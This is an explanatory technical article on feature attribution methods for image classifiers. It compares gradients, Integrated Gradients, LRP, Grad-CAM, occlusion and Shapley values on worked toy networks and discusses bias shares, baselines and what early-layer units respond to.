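# Whether Feature Attribution in Vision Models Shows What the Input Drives

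## What would it mean for an attribution to reflect the input?

Feature attribution techniques explain a machine-learning model's output by scoring the parts of its input. In computer vision, the input is an image and the parts are pixels or small square patches. The result is an attribution map, an array of scores that gives each pixel's contribution to a chosen output and is usually drawn as a heatmap over the image. If a classifier labels a photograph "school bus", the map might give high scores to the yellow bodywork and low scores to the sky. These scores may not match how the pixels actually affected the output, and whether they do depends on what "contribution" means.

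"Feature" has two meanings here. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes feature attribution, where the features are pixels, from data attribution, which credits training examples, and component attribution, which credits parts of the network. Researchers who study network internals also use "feature" for a unit, channel or direction whose activation responds to some property of the image, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Questions about early layers concern features in this internal sense, so it is clearer to call the input coordinates pixels or patches.

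### How an image classifier computes its answer

An image classifier is a stack of layers. In the notation of the textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks*, a network with n layers computes f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))), where x is the image as a list of numbers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each resulting number is the activation of one unit. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, and the model predicts the class with the highest logit.

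The forward pass computes the logits from the image. The backward pass starts from a chosen number, usually a logit, and works back layer by layer to compute how much that number would change if each earlier number changed slightly. It uses the activations stored during the forward pass and does not alter them.

In a convolutional network, each unit takes its inputs from a small window of the previous layer, and each layer applies the same weights at every position. A unit therefore has a position in the image and a receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it through the forward computation. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives the width of this field for a network with a single path from input to output. The width is 1 plus, for each layer, (window width − 1) times the product of the strides of all earlier layers,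 where a layer's stride is the number of positions its window moves per step. Three layers with windows 3 wide and stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 pixels. If the first layer has stride 2, the width is 1 + 2 + 4 + 4 = 11 pixels.

Receptive fields grow quickly with depth. Araujo and colleagues calculate that the receptive field at the final feature map is 195 pixels wide in the image classifier AlexNet, 212 in VGG-16 and 483 in ResNet-50. The usual input to ResNet-50 is 224 pixels wide, so a late unit at one position can depend on the entire picture. It depends more on pixels near the centre of its receptive field, which have more paths to it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre in a roughly Gaussian shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

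### Two attribution tasks

A heatmap over an image can show either which pixels raised or lowered the final output, such as the logit for "school bus", or which pixels activated an internal feature, such as an edge detector in the second layer. The two kinds of heatmap look alike, and people often mistake one for the other.

*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier designed to separate a feature's contribution to the output from the pixels' contributions to that feature. An extra stage rewrites a layer's activations as a sparse mixture of learned patterns, called concepts. Pixel contributions add up exactly to a concept's activation, and concept contributions add up exactly to a logit. In the paper's example, an early "yellow" concept contributes 4.3% of the school bus logit. The pixel contributions to "yellow" show what activated that concept, and they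 would be the same whichever class was being explained.

A map of a concept's activation can differ from a map of its contribution to a logit because the two weight positions in the image differently. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compute the activation by summing over all positions with equal weight, and the contribution by weighting each position by how much the logit depends on it. In an image of a yellow bus parked beside yellow flowers, the activation map for a concept such as yellow should cover both, while the map of its contribution to "school bus" might cover only the bus. In the paper's experiments, the researchers saw no difference between the two kinds of map, so they showed activations throughout. That is reassuring about FaCT, but it is weak evidence about conventional networks.

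### A definition by intervention

The clearest way to define "the input caused this" is with an experiment. A set of pixels drives an activation or output if the activation or output changes when those pixels change and the other pixels, the weights, and any prompt or task instruction stay fixed. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) expresses the importance of a region S as f(x) − f(x∖S), where x∖S is the image with S altered by a stated rule.

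They also distinguish the parts of an X-ray that really show the disease from the parts that really moved the model's prediction, since "ground truth" could mean either. Attribution is about the second. If a classifier detects pneumonia from a label that one hospital's technicians stick on their films, a faithful map highlights the label, even though the label doesn't show the disease.

For example, a first-layer unit that detects edges at one position might have a window of 3 × 3 pixels, with weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right, and a bias of 0.2. Brightness ranges from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If the left column covers a dark strip of 0.1 and the right column covers a bright strip of 0.9, the weighted sum is 3 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 2.4, and adding the bias gives an activation of 2.6.

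If we darken the right column to 0.1, the window becomes uniform and the activation drops to 0.2. So 2.4 of the original 2.6 was locally driven, meaning driven by pixels at the feature's own position. Repainting the rest of the photograph doesn't change the activation, because no pixel outside the window can affect this unit.

The leftover 0.2 appears for any flat window, whether black, grey or white. It is the simplest form of learned prior, an expectation that training stored in the network and that adds to the activation whatever the image shows. No pixel contributes to it, but a method that divides the full 2.6 among the nine pixels has to credit some of them with it. This is one reason FaCT's layers have no bias terms. Priors are harder to isolate in a deep network because every layer can add its own. More generally, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues,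 2023) describes a prediction as a function of the test image and of parameters that are themselves a function of the training set. Every output therefore depends partly on the training images.

Context can also drive a unit in a later layer. For example, an edge unit might add together the responses of simple detectors above, at and below its own position. If we paint the central stretch of the edge flat grey, the unit may stay active because the edge continues above and below, in which case the neighbouring pixels are driving it. A common shortcut in visualisation is to enlarge a layer's grid of activations to the size of the photograph and lay it on top. This puts a bright spot at the unit's own position whether the local pixels, the neighbouring pixels or the bias produced the activation, so a viewer can't tell from the spot which one did.

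The definition is incomplete because the size of an effect depends on the replacement. In the first-layer example, setting the bright column to 0.1 lowers the activation by 2.4, setting it to mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 1.2, and setting it to black lowers it by the full 2.6, because the sum goes negative and the ReLU returns zero. All three edits show that the column matters, but they give different sizes for its effect. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows* (2026) makes the general point that importance has meaning only relative to what counts as "missing". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, set out two main options. One puts reference values into the absent pixels regardless of their surroundings. The other averages the model's output over realistic images that match the pixels left in place. The two options give the same result only when pixels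 are statistically independent, which neighbouring pixels in photographs are not. The first, cruder option also has a practical drawback, since a black square pasted onto a bright wall creates four new edges.

Redundancy is another problem. If either of two strokes is enough to keep a unit active, removing only one changes nothing, but removing both silences the unit. Testing regions one at a time would credit neither stroke.

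Even scores that add up correctly may not show what deleting a pixel would do. In FaCT, the multipliers that turn pixels into contributions depend on the image, so deleting one pixel can change the multipliers of all the others. Deleting a pixel with a contribution of 0.3 therefore may not lower the activation by 0.3. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. That seems right about the scores, but the model is easier to experiment on than most things scientists study, because anyone with a copy can edit the pixels and run it again.

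### How later layers can matter to early ones

Later layers can affect what happens at early ones by three routes. Only one resembles the "top-down" influence that people sometimes say an attribution map shows, in which the network recognises a dog and then goes back to sharpen the dog's outline.

Training is the most pervasive. A network learns by adjusting each weight in proportion to how the error changes with it, and the chain rule of calculus gives that quantity for a weight w in layer j as

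error′(vₙ) × fₙ′(vₙ₋₁) × … × fⱼ₊₁′(vⱼ) × ∂fⱼ/∂w,

where vᵢ is the output of layer i. Every later layer appears in the product. An early unit's weights therefore take the shape that was useful to the layers above it, and a network trained on many breeds of dog can end up with units for fur. Once training stops the weights are fixed, and this influence is history. It still counts, since it determined what the edge detector detects.

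Attribution itself can also bring the influence of later layers into the map. Many methods start at a logit and run a backward pass to the pixels, multiplying by the derivatives of the later layers along the way. The edge detector's activation is 2.6 whichever class is being explained, but the later layers may give it a large positive weight in a map of "cat" and a negative weight in a map of "car". This weighting is correct for a map of the output, which should show how the output used the edge. The mistake is to read the map as a record of what the early layer responded to.

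The remaining route is feedback while the model is running. Some architectures send signals from later layers, or from a text prompt, back into earlier layers, so an early activation can change because of what the later layers computed.

*Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter, defines feedforward networks as having no feedback connections. In a purely feedforward convolutional network, the first layer finishes before the second begins and never runs again, so later layers cannot change its output. Anyone can check this by removing the later layers and repeating the forward pass, which still gives 2.6 for the edge detector. So if a map from such a network seems to show top-down influence on an early layer, the effect comes from the attribution method or from the trained weights, including weights that bring in context from elsewhere in the receptive field. The check should use the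 network in its deployed state because, as Araujo and colleagues note, batch normalisation, a common rescaling step, makes activations depend on the whole image during training but not afterwards.

### Why the question matters

People mostly use these maps to check whether a model relies on the right evidence, and often it doesn't. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists medical imaging classifiers that relied on surgical markings on the skin, chest drains, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, or traces of the scanner or hospital that produced the image. A chest drain is a sign that a doctor has already found and treated the problem, so a model that detects drains can score well on old records and be useless for new patients. *RoentMod* (2025) names heatmaps as one of the three main kinds of technique for finding such shortcuts. Heatmaps have exposed visible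 shortcuts, but experts had to look through large sets of maps by hand.

That use depends on the maps being input-driven in the sense above. A drain is a sharp, bright line, so if a method highlights sharp lines whatever the model does, a reviewer will reject a sound model. The reviewer will also accept a bad model if the method always spreads attribution across the lungs.

A heatmap that highlights the right part of an image may still do little to reveal the model's errors. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi, with 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so a way to spot errors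 would have been useful. For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest and added that measure to an error detector based on the model's own confidence. This never improved detection by more than 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It made detection worse for the convolutional network on the Hanoi images, because concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi.

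This tests whether maps look plausible, not whether they are faithful. A map can correctly show that the model used the lungs even when the model's prediction from them is wrong. Still, the result is strong evidence against trusting a prediction because its heatmap falls on the right organ. For the convolutional network in Hanoi, 57% of flags were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced that share to 50%, while keeping the half the model was most confident about reduced it to 42%.

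## How do attribution methods assign credit to pixels?

A tiny network makes the methods easy to compare, because a reader can work out every score by hand. It has two pixels, a and b, one hidden unit h and one output y:

h = ReLU(2a − b + 0.5)

y = 3h + 1

With a = b = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is 1.5, so h = 1.5 and y = 5.5. Pixel a raises the output, pixel b lowers it, and the two biases, 0.5 and 1, contribute whatever the pixel values are. Attribution methods divide the 5.5 differently, and some are not designed to divide all of it.

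### Gradients

The simplest score is the input gradient, ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ, which measures how fast the output f changes as pixel xᵢ changes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it with one backward pass from a class logit. They plotted its absolute value, using the largest of the three channel values at each pixel for colour images. They argued that near any given image the network behaves like a linear function, f(x) ≈ w·x + c, and that the map shows w without the constant c.

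In the example the ReLU is on, so the gradient is 3 × 2 = 6 for a and 3 × (−1) = −3 for b. This score depends on the weights of every layer and on which ReLUs are on. The biases affect it only by helping to determine which ReLUs are on. If the final "+ 1" became "+ 100", the output would rise to 104.5 but the map would not change.

A gradient measures sensitivity, which can differ a great deal from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose final value is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The gradient favours the second, and anyone with a spare dollar should put it there. But if the investor has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000. To get this second answer,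 gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value:

xᵢ × ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

In the two-pixel network this gives 6 and −3 again, because both pixels equal 1. On photographs it usually makes the map look sharper, though Ancona and colleagues note that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself.

Both scores fail when the output has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output.

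Gradient maps also tend to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Bacha and George (2025) used 50 copies, with noise at 10% of the pixel range, in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model. The average of absolute values, which is also used, isn't the gradient of any smoothed model.

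### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with the flat region by looking at the gradient along the way as well as at the end. The user picks a baseline image x′, often black, and blends it gradually into the real image x. The score is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program makes a series of blends, runs a backward pass on each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the sum within 5% of its exact value. In the levelled-off example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. The credit for x is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, the whole rise in the output.

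The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the change in output between the baseline and the image:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so a user can check the sum, and if it is off, there were too few blends. For the two-pixel network and a baseline of zero, the ReLU stays on along the whole path, so the gradients are constant and the scores are 6 and −3, which sum to 3. The output at the baseline is 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which Integrated Gradients does not assign to either pixel.

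Averaging along a path can make the score reflect how the network treats the blends of baseline and image more than how it treats the image itself. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) gives the example of a function equal to x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and to 3x₁ + x₂ when both exceed 1. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 10 and 6 at (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), so the input that looks more important changes. Yet at both points the function is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Whether this mismatch is an error depends on the question being asked, since the scores correctly account for how the output changed from its baseline value along that particular path.

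### Rules that alter the backward pass

An ordinary backward pass lets the signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU was on during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also sets negative signals to zero at each ReLU. An older method, the deconvolutional network, sets negative signals to zero but ignores whether the ReLU was on. In the two-pixel network, the signal arriving at h is 3, so guided backpropagation gives the same 6 and −3 as the gradient. If the output were y = −3h + 1, the gradient would be −6 and 3, but guided backpropagation would give 0 and 0. Its scores therefore still depend on the weights and on which ReLUs were on, but they leave out any influence the pixels have through a unit that counts against the chosen output.

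Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends back shares of the output. It gives the chosen logit a relevance equal to its own value, then divides each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each one supplied. If unit i supplies zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, whose bias is bⱼ, the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ)

Adding a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum, prevents division by a value near zero. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) explains that ε also absorbs some relevance when the contributions to a unit are weak or contradictory. In the example, y starts with a relevance of 5.5. The hidden unit contributed 4.5 of this, so it receives 4.5, and the bias receives 1. At the next step, a receives 4.5 × 2/1.5 = 6, b receives 4.5 × (−1)/1.5 = −3, and the other bias receives 1.5. The pixels get the same scores as before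 because, as Ancona and colleagues prove, this rule is equivalent to gradient × input in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs.

Some versions of LRP leave bⱼ out of the denominator. The pixels then receive all the relevance, including the share that would otherwise go to the biases. In the example, a gets 11 and b gets −5.5, which sum to 5.5.

This choice also affects a dispute about LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Their example is ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), which differ only in the position of the −1. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, both output 1. Without biases in the denominator, LRP assigns 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in the first network, but 2 and −1 in the second. With biases included, it assigns 3 and −1 in both. Sarpong and Commey list LRP as passing this test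 under its standard rules. Both verdicts can be right, depending on which rule they refer to.

A popular variant passes on positive contributions only. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, write it as the z⁺ rule:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × max(zᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(zₖⱼ, 0)

The z⁺ rule, which LRP users call α1β0, also underlies Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backprop. The general αβ rule multiplies the positive shares by α and subtracts β times the negative ones, with α − β = 1. Without biases, the z⁺ rule assigns all 5.5 to a and nothing to b, although raising b from 0 to 1 lowered the output by 3. The maps look clean because they contain no negative scores, but in deep networks the rule can lose almost all information about the later layers, including which class the map is meant to explain.

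DeepLIFT resembles LRP but works with differences from a baseline. It runs the baseline through the network, records every activation, and replaces the gradient at each nonlinearity with the ratio of the change in its output to the change in its input. Computing the attributions then takes a single backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that its attributions were usually very close to those of Integrated Gradients, except in networks that multiply activations together.

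### Maps from a later layer

Class activation mapping (CAM) assigns credit to positions in the last convolutional layer rather than to pixels. It applies to convolutional networks that average each channel of that layer over all positions, then compute each logit as a weighted sum of the averages plus a bias. If Aᵏ(p) is the activation of channel k at position p, and wₖ is the channel's weight for the class, the map is Σₖ wₖAᵏ(p). The map's average over positions equals the logit minus the bias.

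Grad-CAM extends this to other convolutional networks. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it in three steps. Grad-CAM first computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. It then averages the gradient over positions to get one weight αₖ per channel. Finally, it takes the weighted sum of the channels and keeps only its positive values.

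L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ(p))

On the kind of network CAM requires, αₖ is wₖ divided by the number of positions, so the two maps differ only by that factor and the ReLU.

The layers after the chosen one enter the formula through the gradient, and the layers before it enter only through the activations they produced, so no pixel appears in the formula. The last convolutional layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 has 7 × 7 positions for a 224-pixel image, so the program stretches each score over a square 32 pixels wide. If we treat h as a layer with a single position, Grad-CAM gives it 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 and assigns that value to both pixels, including the one that lowered the output.

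Several later CAM methods weight the channels differently. Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time and measures how far the score falls. Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern of variation among the activations and does not use the class, so its map shows what the layer contains rather than what the output depended on.

For vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let the patches exchange information, a common attribution method is attention rollout. Each layer has a matrix A of attention weights, which measure how much each patch draws from every other. Rollout multiplies the matrices (A + I)/2 across layers, where the identity matrix I represents the information that each patch carries forward unchanged. Because it uses only the attention weights, rollout ignores the content that patches pass to one another, the non-attention layers, and the choice of class. Sarpong and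 Commey also cite findings that quite different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion applies the definition by intervention directly. It covers a patch S with grey or black, runs the network again, records f(x) − f(x∖S), and repeats this across the image. Because the method uses only the network's outputs, its scores reflect the whole network, including the biases. Ancona and colleagues show that the resulting map depends heavily on patch size. In their example, the map highlighted the main subject only when the patches were large, because the network didn't need any single small piece of it.

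In the two-pixel network, setting a to 0 turns the ReLU off and lowers y from 5.5 to 1, so a scores 4.5. Setting b to 0 raises y to 8.5, so b scores −3. The score for a is 4.5 rather than 6 because y stops falling once the ReLU is off, which a gradient taken at the image cannot reflect.

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, average over every order in which the pixels could appear. If v(S) is the output when only the pixels in S are present and d is the number of pixels, pixel i gets

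φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of pixels without i. With zero standing for absence, v is 2.5 for no pixels, 8.5 for a alone, 1 for b alone and 5.5 for both. Pixel a adds 6 if it comes first and 4.5 if it comes second, so it gets 5.25. Pixel b adds −1.5 or −3 and gets −2.25.

The averaging solves the redundancy problem in one-at-a-time occlusion by giving two interchangeable strokes half the credit each. In other cases the averaging is harder to defend. For example, Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients credits only x₁, the input that sets the minimum, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

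Calculating Shapley values exactly for d features takes 2ᵈ evaluations of the network, which is too many to run when the features are pixels. KernelSHAP samples some of the subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs, and people usually apply it to a few dozen image regions instead of single pixels. LIME fits a similar regression with different weights, so its scores are not necessarily Shapley values. RISE runs the network on thousands of randomly masked images and, without fitting a regression, gives each pixel the average output over the images where it is visible.

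### The share that belongs to no pixel

The table shows the scores for the two-pixel network, with zero as the baseline wherever a method needs one.

| Method | a | b | Sum | Left over from 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 6 | −3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6 | −3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| LRP, biases in the denominator | 6 | −3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| LRP, biases left out | 11 | −5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
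| LRP, positive contributions only | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 5.25 | −2.25 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | 4.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 4 |

A left-over of zero is a warning sign here. The network outputs 2.5 when both pixels are black, so a method that attributes all 5.5 to the pixels credits them with 2.5 that they didn't contribute.

Srinivas and Fleuret propose reporting the biases' share openly. They prove that for any ReLU network

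f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ × ∂f/∂bⱼ

where the second sum runs over every bias in the network. In the example, the first bias contributes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and the second contributes 1 × 1 = 1. The full-gradient decomposition is therefore 6 and −3 for the pixels, plus 1.5 and 1 for the biases, which accounts for all 5.5 without a baseline. A map of the pixels alone can't carry this information. Even a linear model of d pixels has d weights and a bias, one number more than the map has room for.

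The biases include implicit ones as well as the parameters called biases. Batch normalisation adds an implicit bias by subtracting a stored average from each channel, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Activation functions other than the ReLU also add implicit biases.

The bias share still depends on the image, because the pixels help determine whether the unit is on. If b rose to 3, the sum inside the ReLU would be −0.5, the unit would switch off, and the first bias's 1.5 would vanish from the output. In a deep network, almost every bias passes through units that can switch off like this. Full gradients therefore divide up the current output exactly, but they don't predict the output after an edit large enough to switch a unit on or off.

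A bias in a convolutional layer acts at every position, so its contributions form a grid that can be drawn over the image. FullGrad, the heatmap version, takes the absolute value of each grid and of the gradient × input map, rescales each to run from 0 to 1, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. Srinivas and Fleuret call the result approximate. The rescaling destroys the exact sum, and the biases of fully connected layers are left out because they have no position. A bright area in a FullGrad map may also come largely from stored constants that the image switched on there, so it is poor evidence of which pixels supplied the activation.

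In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles the output. The gradient then stays the same from a zero baseline to the image, so gradient × input must equal Integrated Gradients. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, trained three image classifiers with and without biases. Without biases, the two methods agreed to within 1.2% for AlexNet, 0.4% for VGG-16 and a rounding error for ResNet-50. With biases, they differed by 79%, 98% and 94% on average. The methods' close agreement in the two-pixel example is therefore unusual, because the ReLU there never switches along the path, while a great many do in a real network with biases.

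Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly. The share of images with the right label among the top five guesses fell from 79.2% to 78.5% for AlexNet, from 90.4% to 90.3% for VGG-16 and from 92.6% to 91.1% for ResNet-50. Bias-free networks are therefore a reasonable option for someone who is training a model anyway. They don't help with a model already in use, and they don't remove learned priors, since the weights also encode them.

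### What counts as absent

The unassigned part of the output also depends on the baseline. For the two-pixel network, Integrated Gradients from a mid-grey baseline of (0.5, 0.5) assigns 3 and −1.5 to the pixels and leaves 4 unassigned. From a white baseline of (1, 1), it assigns zero to both pixels and leaves all 5.5 unassigned. From a = 0 and b = 1, it assigns 4.5 and 0. All three attributions are complete for the same network and image, but each accounts for the change in output from a different baseline.

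Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline x′ that carries no signal and whose output f(x′) is close to zero, so that a user can ignore the remainder. For object recognition, they suggest a black image. They were explaining class probabilities, and a classifier with a thousand classes usually gives any particular class a tiny probability on a black image. Logits don't tend to be close to zero on a black image, so anyone who explains logits should report f(x′) next to the map.

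A black baseline has another drawback. The factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for a black pixel, so the tyres of a school bus get no credit even if the model depends on them. A baseline of zeros is not always black, however. Many networks, including the one Simonyan and colleagues used, take images with the average colour already subtracted. For these networks, an array of zeros is an average image, roughly a uniform grey, so mid-toned pixels lose their credit instead.

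Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline avoids choosing an arbitrary colour, but the copy already contains the image's large shapes and colours. Inside an evenly painted door, the blurred and original pixels are almost identical, so their scores are close to zero. The map will therefore favour edges and texture whatever the network uses. Expected Gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from the training images, so no single colour is invisible. As *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes, the scores then add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines, so pixels get credit only for how this image's output differs from the average output for typical images.

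Occlusion and Shapley values also require a choice of baseline to fill in missing pixels. The plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and attention rollout need no baseline. The full-gradient decomposition doesn't need one either, but it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value, so that product is zero wherever the pixel's value is zero.

### From a logit to an internal unit

The function f in these formulas does not have to be a logit. Simonyan and colleagues noted that gradients can explain activity in any layer, and Ancona and colleagues define attribution for any chosen target neuron. Bacha and George score how strongly one training image influenced a prediction, then take the gradient of that score to produce a heatmap over the training image.

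To explain the hidden unit in the example, we start the backward pass at h, so the output weight of 3 and the final bias of 1 are not used. Gradient × input gives 2 for a and −1 for b, and the bias adds 0.5, for a total of 1.5. For the edge detector in the previous section, the same method gives 2.7 for the bright column and −0.3 for the dark column, and the bias adds the remaining 0.2 of the activation of 2.6.

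The target has to be a single number, but a channel in a convolutional layer has one activation at every position, so the user must choose a position or add the positions together. The sum can hide which pixels drove which position. The map is also blank when a unit is off. With a = 1 and b = 3, h and its gradient are both zero, even though pixel b turned the unit off. Starting from the sum before the ReLU avoids this problem. So does Integrated Gradients, which gives 1 to a and −1.5 to b for the unit's fall from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.

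Conductance answers a related question: how much of the pixels' effect on the output passes through a given unit? Sarpong and Commey write it as

Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h)(∂h/∂xᵢ) dα

with both derivatives taken along the path from the baseline. For h it comes to 3, the whole change in y, because every route from the pixels runs through h. The factor ∂f/∂h brings the later layers back in, so a unit's conductance changes with the class being explained.

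## How do researchers find out what an early-layer feature responds to?

An attribution that starts at an internal unit shows which pixels supplied the unit's activation in one image. To learn what the unit responds to in general, researchers need to study its activations on many images or examine its weights. In the first layer the weights are enough, because each one multiplies a pixel value. We can draw the weights of the edge detector from the opening section as a picture, with dark squares for negative weights and bright squares for positive ones. The picture shows a dark bar beside a bright bar, and together with the bias of 0.2 it describes the unit completely.

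From the second layer on, the weights multiply other units' activations, so visualizing the weights helps only if you already know what those units respond to.

### Finding the images and pixels that activate a unit

Next, researchers usually run the network on a large collection of photographs, record the unit's activation at every position, and keep the image patches that produced the highest activations. Each patch is the size of the unit's receptive field, so it contains every pixel that could have affected the activation.

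The image patches that activate a feature most strongly often suggest what it responds to, but they can mislead, because things that occur together in photographs also occur together in the patches. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied a unit in the convolutional image classifier InceptionV1 and found many clocks among the images that activated it most, although the unit responds to curves. The top patches are also extreme cases, so they don't show the weak activations that make up most of a unit's activity.

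A patch the size of the receptive field usually shows too much. Influence concentrates near the centre, as Luo and colleagues found, so objects in the outer part may have had almost no effect. Their result describes an average over images. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, instead compute an "instance-specific effective receptive field", which is an attribution map for what happened at one position in one image. In convolutional networks they treat the activations of all channels at position j as a vector vⱼ, and work out the part v̂ᵢ→ⱼ that each position i in the layer below supplied. The share of position i is

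μᵢ→ⱼ = (v̂ᵢ→ⱼ · vⱼ) / ‖vⱼ‖²

The shares add up to 1, and repeating the calculation down to the image gives a map over pixels. Layers after the chosen one don't affect the map. But the map is for the whole vector, so it can't separate two channels that are active at the same position.

Deconvolution, an older method that Zeiler and Fergus introduced in 2013, traces a unit's activation back to pixels. They took an image that strongly activated a unit, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and sent the remaining one backwards through the filters. Many networks have max-pooling steps, which keep only the largest activation in each small window. At these steps, deconvolution returns the signal to the position of that activation.

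For the edge detector, deconvolution produces the filter itself, multiplied by the activation of 2.6, whatever the photograph. In deeper layers, it removes negative values at each ReLU whether or not the ReLU was on, so the photograph affects the result only through the starting activation and the pooling positions. A deconvolution picture is therefore better evidence of the pattern the weights favour than of the pixels that drove this activation.

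The image border can also activate an early unit. Some windows extend past the border, and most convolutional networks fill the missing positions with zeros, which is called padding. On a uniformly grey photograph with a brightness of 0.5, the edge detector's activation is 0.2 in the interior. At the left border, the left column of its window contains only zeros, so the weighted sum is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the activation is 1.7. Gradient × input attributes the 1.5 to the grey pixels in the right column, although the photograph contains no edge.

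Units in later layers can pick up this signal if their receptive fields reach the border, so information about position spreads inwards with depth. If a network subtracts the average colour first, zero padding is equivalent to mid-grey, and the false edge appears along bright or dark borders instead. Moving the same content away from the border is a simple way to check whether the border causes the response.

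### Optimising an image to excite a unit

Feature visualisation creates an image instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the unit's activation h with respect to the pixels, and changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises h:

x ← x + η × ∂h/∂x

Here η is a small step size. The weights stay fixed, and the program repeats the step hundreds of times, usually with extra terms that discourage unnatural noise. For the edge detector, the left column darkens to 0 and the right column brightens to 1, which gives an activation of 3.2. The middle column has weights of zero, so it keeps its initial noise.

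Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue in *Zoom In* that this establishes a causal link, since everything in the finished image is there because it made the unit fire more. That is nearly right, apart from leftovers like the middle column. But the image shows only that the pattern can excite the unit, not what excites it in photographs or how strongly.

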